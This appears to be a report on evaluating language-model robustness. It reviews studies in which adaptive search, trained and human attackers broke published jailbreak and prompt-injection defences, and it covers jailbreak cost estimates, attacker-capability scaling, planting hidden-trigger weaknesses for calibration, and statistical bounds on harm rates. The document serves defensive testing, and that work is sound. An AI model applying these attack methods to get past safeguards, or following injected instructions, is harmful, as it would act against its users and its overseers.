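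Exploitability measured within a population has the same limitation. Ma and colleagues' formula measures how much either side could gain by switching to another mixture of models already in its population. It leaves out attackers outside the population, so the defender's true worst case can be far higher than the measured one. In the three-attack example, if the population held one role-play specialist and one translation specialist, the measured worst case would be 2% instead of 40%, because neither attacker uses long conversations. With only one attacker and one defender, neither side has another model to switch to, so exploitability within the population is zero however bad the defender is.

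The fall from 6.2 to 0.8 that Ma and colleagues report therefore means that the models in the two populations had become hard for one another to exploit. A developer using their method could get a better figure by training a new attacker against the defenders' final mixture and measuring how much more harm it causes than the current attackers do. This comes closer to the double-oracle test. But if the new attacker causes no more harm, the developer has to find out whether it could have found a weakness at all.

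## How much can a weak test attacker hide?

A published robustness figure is usually the success rate of whichever attackers the developer tried. Testing the same defender with a better attacker gives a lower bound on how much that figure understates the worst-case success rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

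Some of these defences target jailbreaks, where the user tries to get harmful content out of the model. The others target prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attacker uses the model's internals to work out which changes to a prompt would help.
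- A trained attacker is a language model that learns from the target's replies and a score. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each target, and it could read how the defence worked.
- A search attacker keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per target.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they chose the attacker they thought most likely to succeed. Depending on the attack, the attacker could see the model's internals, its output probabilities or only its text. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be beaten at all.

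The table compares the search attacker with a static attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents use tools such as email and calendars. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. Spotlighting adds markings that distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The filters are separate models that screen for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

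| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
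| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model and reran the static test would have seen a perfect score, but the model already had that score without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where a static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against the undefended model.

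A developer can't fix this by applying a standard correction to static results, because defences with a static rate of 0% had search rates from 47% to 89%. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, so it might not qualify as a permissible defender.

RPO, a prompting defence against jailbreaks, did no better. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attacker 96%.

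Even the search results understate the worst case. Together, the human competitors beat every challenge they faced, while the search attacker succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios that both tried. This comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best individual to attempt all 29 also did better than the search, succeeding on 75%.

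The competition also shows how much a robustness figure depends on whether developers measure the share of attacks that succeed or whether any attack succeeds. In one challenge, which used GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. A developer could report that as near-perfect robustness, even though someone had found a working attack.

### Defences trained on earlier attacks

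Three of the 12 defences closely resemble adversarial safety training because their developers trained a model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in every case against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attacker reached 96%.

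MetaSecAlign is Llama-3.3 70B with further training. Nasr and colleagues attacked both models, and comparing the results gives an idea of what the extra training achieved.

| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training stopped six out of seven successful attacks in the static test, but only one in 25 in the search test. It also made the remaining attacks in the search test take two to three times as many queries to find. Part of the weakness may come from MetaSecAlign's training not involving tool calls, which AgentDojo's tasks do involve.

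Other researchers have broken Circuit Breakers independently. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate with three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. Their attack alters the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user cannot do, but Nasr and colleagues got the same result with text alone.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models. Its attacks, designed with full access to the models and defences, succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. One defence trained a Vicuna-7B agent on attacks it had already resisted. This cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 56% to 12%, but attacks optimised against the newly trained agent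 succeeded more than half the time.

Their results also suggest that testing with a powerful attacker can still be misleading if the attacker ignores the defence. One defence paraphrases incoming text to break up adversarial strings. On a Llama agent, strings optimised without regard to the paraphrasing succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 54% for strings optimised to survive it.

All of these defences learned from attacks prepared in advance, and training against an attacker that keeps adapting might work better. Nasr and colleagues point to image classifiers, which gained meaningful robustness only from training that included a search for new attacks in its loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

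For language models the evidence is less encouraging. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small Qwen agent on attacks that included the output of a learned attacker. The average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, although one family of attacks became more successful. The success rate of a new search attacker fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training helped, but the static test understated the remaining risk by about half. He and colleagues point to a weakness in the learned attacker, which concentrated on two templates, much as the co-trained attackers in the previous section narrowed their tactics.

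Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested, comes closer to the game described at the start. Its developers used a minimax objective to train a detector against attacks designed to evade it, and they reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker bypassed it every time on two text-classification tasks. The attacker scored poorly at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them. A tester who gave up during the early failures would have concluded that the detector was robust.

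He and colleagues propose a remedy that rewards the attacker for variety and teaches the agent to check each action against the user's request. It kept the success rate of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is a much better result, but they were testing their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences for image classifiers, all of which had already gone through an attempt at adaptive testing. A developer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is robust until outsiders have also tried to break it.

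### Better attacks or more attempts?

Static attacks usually get one try at each target, while adaptive attackers get many. Some of the gap in their success rates would appear even if the adaptive attacker learned nothing from its earlier tries.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how attack success grows with the number of tries. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another on 21 agent tasks, with up to 15 rounds per contest. Only the attacker remembered earlier rounds.

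| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues had adjusted the tasks to let attacks emerge over several rounds, which may have made the jump larger than it would be on typical tasks.

An experiment on three of the tasks tested whether learning mattered by giving two attackers 15 tries each. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while the attacker that couldn't see them won none.

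*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports a different result for jailbreaks. Its strongest defence adds safety instructions to the prompt and has the model review its own reply. On a sample of 100 harmful requests to a Qwen model, static prompts succeeded on 11. An attacker with ten tries succeeded on 41 without seeing any replies and on 48 when it could read them, so most of the increase came from repeated tries.

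The two results are compatible. Even when Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker could not see the reply, it learned that each attempt had failed and could try something new, whereas Jain and colleagues' attacker without a history could not do this. Their tasks may also reward learning more than ordinary jailbreaks do.

A gain from retrying does not necessarily mean that the original estimate was wrong. The worst-case harm rate is a rate per attempt, whereas these experiments count how many targets the attacker succeeds against within a budget of attempts. If an attacker needs ten tries for every success, the rate per attempt is only 10%. But if a successful prompt keeps working, the attacker can reuse it, and the failed tries were needed only to find it.

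Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying the inputs from 62 successful contests. The same sequence beat the same model again in 67% of trials, so most of the successes were not flukes. The sequences worked against the other models in only 12% of trials. Bayoumi and colleagues found even less transfer. Of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen, 7% also beat Llama behind the same defence. A collection of attacks that worked on other models is therefore a poor test of a new model.

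Static tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, Bayoumi and colleagues compared Spotlighting with a simple reminder to refuse harmful requests. Static prompts succeeded 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting and 8.0% against the reminder. With ten adaptive tries, attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the reminder.

Adaptive attackers also vary greatly in strength. *PISmith* (2026) reports that three search methods averaged between 11% and 21% success on a single try against the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while an earlier trained attacker reached 48%. A developer who used only the search methods could truthfully report an adaptive test and still underestimate the attack success rate by at least 27 points.

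### Objections to the comparison

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence. This suits a worst-case estimate, which calls for the strongest attack available, though it would be unfair if they wanted an average. Readers cannot use the results to rank defences or attack methods, because different defences faced different attackers and benchmarks.

Their choice of defences is a more serious limitation. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted material, because attacks on these systems were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. One such system, CaMeL, enforces security rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several systems that do this reportedly almost eliminate attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark.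 Such systems suit a limited range of tasks, but they are a reason not to conclude that every defence would fail. The evidence is much stronger against defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack.

The search attacks needed less computing than the assumption of large resources suggests. When a search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, and progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Knowing about the defence helped but was not essential. Against MELON on Llama, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% when it knew the details. Training an attacker takes more resources, so the results for StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel are better evidence about determined attackers than about casual ones.

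Most of the 12 defences came from research papers. The tests included a Google product, Model Armor, and two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, but they did not reproduce everything a company can do to block attacks. For example, a company that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests might stop an attacker who needs 50 tries.

Newer models also resist attacks better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5, though adaptive attacks still succeeded far more often than static ones. Developers therefore should not assume that a current commercial system would fail 90% of the time. But attack success rose to 8.19% at the next point release, and a one-shot persuasion attack that had worked 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 now worked 7.63% of the time. Developers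 need to repeat the test for every release, even when the changes look minor.

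## Can the strength of the attacker be bounded?

Every attacker in the previous section had limits. Nasr and colleagues' search attacker, for example, could send up to 800 queries per target, and would probably have succeeded less often with 80. Developers can't test against every possible attacker, but they can decide which attackers matter and what resources to assume those attackers have.

Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the set of attackers who can operate within a budget $B$. The worst-case harm rate within that budget, and the budget-limited exploitability, are

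$$H_B(D) = \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_B} h(A,D) \qquad\qquad E_B(D) = H_B(D) - v^*$$

Here $v^*$ is the game value at the largest budget the developer is considering. If the budget allows several attempts, the whole series counts as one play of the game, and $h$ is the probability that at least one reply is harmful.

Neither quantity can fall as the budget grows, though for exploitability this holds only if $v^*$ stays fixed. An attacker with \$1,000 can do anything that an attacker with \$100 can do, so a larger budget only adds to the set of possible attackers, and adding options cannot lower a maximum. The defender in the three-attack example, which fails on 5% of each kind of attack, shows why $v^*$ must stay fixed. If attackers could use only role-play, its exploitability would be 5 points, because a permissible defender could reduce the harm rate to zero by being more lenient elsewhere.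 With all three attacks allowed, its exploitability is zero. Its worst-case harm rate is 5% either way, which is another reason to base the release decision on the harm rate.

A budget limits the resources attackers can use, but the tester still has to find the strongest attack within it. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on $H_B(D)$. Measured success can even fall when the budget grows, as it did in poker when local best response had more bets to choose from. The developer should then keep the higher result from the smaller budget.

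### Ways to state a budget

| Limit on | Example | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attackers see only the model's text | The model's parameters may leak, or attacks on another model may transfer |
| Attempts | 800 queries per target | Attackers can open many accounts or practise on a similar model |
| Compute | $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack | A better algorithm gets more from the same computing |
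| Money | \$14,000 at current prices | Computing gets cheaper, and attackers share their tools |
| Time | One month of work | Many people can work in parallel |
| Skill | Random combinations of public techniques | Experts publish methods that beginners can copy |

A complete budget has to cover all six, because attackers can often make up for a shortage of one with more of another. The developer also has to be able to enforce or justify each limit. A company that hosts its model can count queries and suspend accounts, but once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can make unlimited attempts in private.

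### Repeated attempts

Attempts are the easiest part of a budget to put into a formula. For $N$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as for a group of training prompts:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At $p = 0.1\%$, an attacker's chance of success is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. To keep an attacker with 1,000 attempts below a 1% chance of success, the developer would need to reduce $p$ to about 0.001%.

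Real attempts vary in their chance of success because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. The table below compares three hypothetical defenders that each fail on 1% of first attempts, averaged over many requests.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary around 1% | One request in 100 always works, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
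| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 78% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot tell these defenders apart. In the third column, the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters here are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 49.5$. For large $N$, the share of requests that the attacker gets answered is then approximately

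$$1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The remaining failures shrink slowly, because they increasingly come from requests with almost no chance of success.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses the same distribution to predict the attack success rate over many attempts from a test with few. From 100 samples, its method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The paper also found that some models that look robust in standard tests fail rapidly as attempts accumulate.

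The shape of the curve can change with the attack. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports slow growth of the form $1-Ck^{-\nu}$ over $k$ samples when the attack is weak or absent. Under a stronger attack, the form is

$$1-Ck^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

One would expect the extra factor if a strong attack gave even the hardest requests some minimum chance of success, since each new sample would then remove at least a fixed share of the remaining failures. A developer who fits a curve to weak attacks and extends it to thousands of attempts would therefore underestimate how often strong attacks succeed.

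Attempts are not independent either. An attacker who repeats one failed idea gains less than the formula predicts, but one who learns from failure can gain much more, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The formula is therefore not an upper bound, even when the developer knows $p$ exactly for the first attempt.

### The capability gap

Skill is harder to quantify. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues approached it through general ability. They tested 22 attacker models against a range of targets, in more than 500 pairings, and removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse to take part. In each pairing, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests. Attackers used PAIR, which rewrites prompts, and in some pairings also Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation. When a pairing used both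 methods, the researchers kept the higher success rate.

They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The function $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is called the logit of $p$. An attacker that scores 50% is one unit behind a target that scores 73%.

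For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the logit of the attack success rate to the gap. They summarise the typical line by two numbers, $k = 1.5$ and $b = -0.7$. These look like a slope and an intercept, but the fits for individual targets contradict that reading. Leaving out the four early Llama models that the study treats as outliers, the median intercept is $+1.23$. The number $-0.7$ matches the median horizontal shift instead, so the line is

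$$\text{logit(success)} = 1.5\,(\delta + 0.7)$$

A revised version from February 2026, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, has a slope of 1.73 and a second number of $-0.79$. The choice between the two readings makes a large difference:

| Capability gap | 2025 line | Revised line, −0.79 as a shift | Revised line, −0.79 as an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (attacker weaker) | 39% | 41% | 7% |
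| 0 (equal) | 74% | 80% | 31% |
| +1 (attacker stronger) | 93% | 96% | 72% |

On the mistaken reading, a target would usually withstand an equally capable attacker. On the reading that fits the data, it usually would not.

At a gap of zero, failure rates vary widely across targets. The individual lines give 18% for Llama-3.2-1B, 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B, and less than 2% for Llama-2-7B, one of the outliers. The figure for OpenAI's o3 is 67%, but this is extrapolated because every attacker in the study was weaker than o3. Panfilov and colleagues attribute much of the variation to differences in safety training. A developer therefore cannot determine a new defender's risk from its exam score.

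The slope is more useful because it suggests how much testing with a weak attacker might understate the risk. Each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If a test attacker succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker one unit more capable would succeed about 4% of the time, and an attacker two units more capable about 17%. This assumes the defender follows the typical slope, which the developer can check by testing with attackers of several strengths.

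An exam score is only a rough measure of a model's ability to attack. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. They also acknowledge that the law may fail if training turns a weaker model into a strong attacker. Go is an extreme case, since the attackers that beat KataGo lose to amateurs.

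The same caution applies to their forecast that human attackers will lose effectiveness as models become more capable than people. They represent a person as an attacker that scores 89.8% on the exam and uses the same kinds of attack as the models, but the people who beat every challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition could invent their own attacks.

### More reasoning for the defender

The defender can also use more compute, by letting a reasoning model work through a problem in text for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps against attacks. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without adversarially training them for the tasks.

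In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a website where the attacker had planted instructions to reply with a particular word. Zaremba and colleagues also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the prompt, the number of tries, or the number of planted instructions.

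More reasoning usually lowered the success rate on these tasks, often towards zero. In some cases the rate rose before it fell, possibly because a model needs a certain amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

Extra reasoning did not reliably protect the model against realistic requests for harmful content. Zaremba and colleagues took such requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and had an automated attacker rephrase them. The attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy, and its success rate did not fall as the model reasoned for longer. Even human evaluators often disagreed about which replies broke the policy.

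Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference by listing what a safe reply requires. The model must separate instructions from other text, a rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule correctly to an unfamiliar case. Longer reasoning helps with the last requirement. If the rule is vague, the developer has to rewrite it, which changes what the judge counts as harmful and therefore changes the game.

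Any statement of test conditions should include the defender's reasoning budget. Zaremba and colleagues also describe an attack meant to shorten the model's reasoning. A developer who tests with long reasoning therefore needs to know whether users can shorten it through a setting or the prompt.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, states the attacker's budget in dollars. It estimates the cost of finding a technique that reliably gets a leading model to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks.

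They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. They then screened the combinations in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight harmful requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on at least half.
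3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The results from July 2026 were:

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
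| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,000 |

The spread is more than a hundredfold. Skill also mattered a lot for the two weaker models. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any one model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones.

The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so it falls when many of them are variants of one another. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of the first success, discounting near-duplicates and including the cost of confirming that the technique is reliable. For Grok the estimate is between \$102 and \$206, depending on the domain, with no universal jailbreak found in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives \$24 for Grok's cyber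 domain, where the estimated cost of a first success is \$206.

The price also depends on how efficiently the attacker searches. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening stage and tested every combination in full would pay between \$719 and \$954 for a first success against Grok, and between \$1,900 and \$6,200 against Gemini. This is roughly five to eleven times as much as with screening. None of the prices includes the cost of building FAR.AI's tools.

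For the two models that resisted the attack, \$14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what an attacker using this method would have to spend, if a universal jailbreak exists. The figure reflects the amount of testing, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the 95% upper bound on the share of combinations that work is 0.3%, or about 300,000 out of 100 million.

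A model could also hold while still giving harmful replies. A technique that worked on half the requests in a domain would not count as universal, though it might be enough for an attacker with one particular request. The automated evaluators also made the threshold harder to reach, because they missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues compared them with human labels. If they missed that share of every technique's successes, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. These misses are unlikely to explain the zeros, however, because people checked 200 randomly chosen replies from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

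The largest omission is adaptive attackers. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its replies, which broke most of the 12 defences in the previous section. They present their standard as a minimum. Failing it is strong evidence against release, but passing it is little evidence that a model would withstand an adaptive attacker with the same \$14,000.

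### Planted weaknesses

When a test attacker finds nothing, a developer needs some idea of which weaknesses it would have found if they existed. The developer can learn this by planting weaknesses and checking which ones the attacker finds, much as poker attackers can be tested on small games with known answers.

Planting a weakness is not difficult. FAR.AI's research page *model evaluation* reports that further training can teach models to comply with arbitrary harmful requests, and that hidden triggers can make such changes stealthier. A calibration test could then work as follows:

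1. One team makes several copies of the defender and trains a different weakness into most of them. It leaves the others unchanged.
2. The team confirms that each weakness works and records how often.
3. A second team, which does not know which copies are which, runs the test attacker on all of them with the same budget as in the real test.
4. The teams compare results and calculate what share of the weaknesses the attacker found, how much of each one's success rate it recovered, and how much it spent.

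The weaknesses should vary in difficulty. Testing for a weakness that almost any attacker will find, such as giving in to every role-play, doesn't help the developer choose between attackers. Neither does testing for one that almost no attacker will find, such as giving in only when the prompt contains a random 20-character password.

Suppose the attacker finds 90% of the planted weaknesses and then finds none in the real defender. If the developer had thought there was a 50% chance that the defender had a weakness of this kind, that chance falls to

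$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

The calculation applies only to weaknesses that are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the attacker would find just 30% of natural weaknesses, the chance falls only to 41%. Experiments on planted weaknesses can't measure the detection rate for natural ones, because testers can plant only weaknesses they have thought of. For example, before 2022, a team calibrating an attacker for KataGo would have had little reason to plant a blind spot for ring-shaped groups of stones.

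Calibration is more informative when the attacker does poorly. If it misses most of the planted weaknesses, its failure to find any in the real defender is weak evidence that there are none, and the developer learns this before relying on the attacker.

Another approach is to give the attacker a task that is known to be possible. *Claudini* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents design attack algorithms. In part of the project, the algorithm must find a 15-token prompt that makes a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. A suitable prompt is known to exist, so any failure is due to the algorithm. Unlike in poker, skill on this artificial task carried over to a real target.

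### Better attacks on the same budget

The agents in *Claudini* had 33 published attack methods, their results, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. They proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, ran it, studied the result and tried again, largely without human help. These algorithms use a model's internal calculations, so they apply directly only to models whose parameters the attacker has.

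The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best published method got past the filter 48% of the time. Two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time using the same amount of compute.

The second target was MetaSecAlign 70B, which Nasr and colleagues also attacked. The agents developed their algorithms on the random-token task, using three smaller models unrelated to MetaSecAlign. The best algorithm then succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method reached 82% even with automatically tuned settings. The attacker only had to make the model output a single word, so the 100% success rate does not mean that every harmful action would be as easy to obtain.

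Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting earlier methods. On the random-token task, Claude Opus 4.6's best error score rose from 0.12 to 2.12 when it could not build on the library of 33 methods. This makes the result less impressive as invention, but it is just as relevant to a developer because a real attacker can read the same papers.

The effect of these improvements depends on how the budget is measured. If $\mathcal{A}_B$ contains every algorithm that runs within a given amount of computing, it already included the new algorithms, so the filter's true worst case did not change when the agents found them, and the earlier figure of 48% was too low. If the budget is measured in dollars or skill, the worst case can rise, because a public algorithm lets a beginner do what previously took an expert, and cheaper computing lets the same money buy more attempts.

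*Claudini* argues that this kind of automated research should become the minimum standard for testing defences. Developers of closed models can run attacks that need the model's parameters, which outsiders cannot, and can give their agents more compute than they expect real attackers to have. Neither advantage puts an upper bound on attackers' strength, and both shrink over time. Published attacks add to the library that the next agent starts from, so developers have to repeat the test as methods improve, even if the defender has not changed.

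## How should the remaining risk be stated?

Suppose a developer runs the best attackers it can build within a chosen budget and sees no harmful replies. The true harm rate could still be above zero, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. But the developer can calculate how high the rate would have to be for a clean result to be surprising.

If each trial independently produces harm with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ trials are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

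$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one 300-trial test in 20 would come out clean. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

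### What counts as a trial

The bound applies only to the attacks the trials sample. If one attacker sends 300 independently drawn prompts and all of them fail, the developer has bounded that attacker's success rate but learned little about other attackers' rates. In the three-attack example, the co-trained attacker could send thousands of prompts without trying a long conversation.

To learn about new attackers, the developer has to sample attackers. If it trains ten independently, from different starting points, and all ten fail, then $n$ is 10, regardless of how many prompts each one sent.

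| Test with no successes | What the test bounds | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker, 300 independent prompts | That attacker's success rate per prompt | 1% |
| 10 attackers, 30 prompts each | Chance that a new attacker trained the same way succeeds within 30 prompts | 26% |
| 10 attackers, 100,000 prompts each | Chance that a new attacker trained the same way succeeds within 100,000 prompts | 26% |
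| 59 attackers, 100,000 prompts each | The same | 5% |

Longer attacks make the result more useful because the bound then covers more persistent attackers, but lowering the percentage requires testing more attackers. Even if 59 attackers all fail, the result does not bound the worst-case harm rate within a budget, because a different training method could produce an attacker unlike any of those tested.

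The same rule applies to human testers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) counts a hundred prompts as a single trial when one expert sends them all and adjusts each one to the last reply. A second trial would need a different person to start over, with no shared notes.

Fixed lists of prompts have a milder form of this problem, because their writers often produce many variations on one template. If prompts come in families of $m$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry roughly as much information as

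$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a list of 520 prompts is worth about 153.

Developers sometimes leave unclear whether they are counting prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. The rate per reply matters more for deployment, because users receive replies.

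### How much a clean test can prove

An upper bound does not tell a developer how far to change its mind. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. The model is either unsafe, with harm rate $p_u$, or acceptable, with a lower rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For $n$ clean trials it is

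$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. Kaur's worked example uses 520 prompts, the size of the public list AdvBench, to test whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so a developer who began with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to only 44%.

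The next table applies the formula to other harm rates, again starting from 50%.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Acceptable model's harm rate | Probability of unsafe after 520 clean replies | Probability of unsafe after 1 harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

When failures are fairly common, a clean test is strong evidence that a model is acceptable. In the first row, even a result of one harmful reply favours the acceptable model, because an unsafe model would have produced about five. When failures are rare, both models would usually pass, so passing is almost no evidence of which one was tested.

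Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a test with no harmful replies, so a developer can calculate the ceiling from the formula before running the test. If a developer can run 100,000 independent trials, and an acceptable model has half the unsafe model's harm rate, then no result can halve the odds that the model is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence rather than asking for longer lists of prompts.

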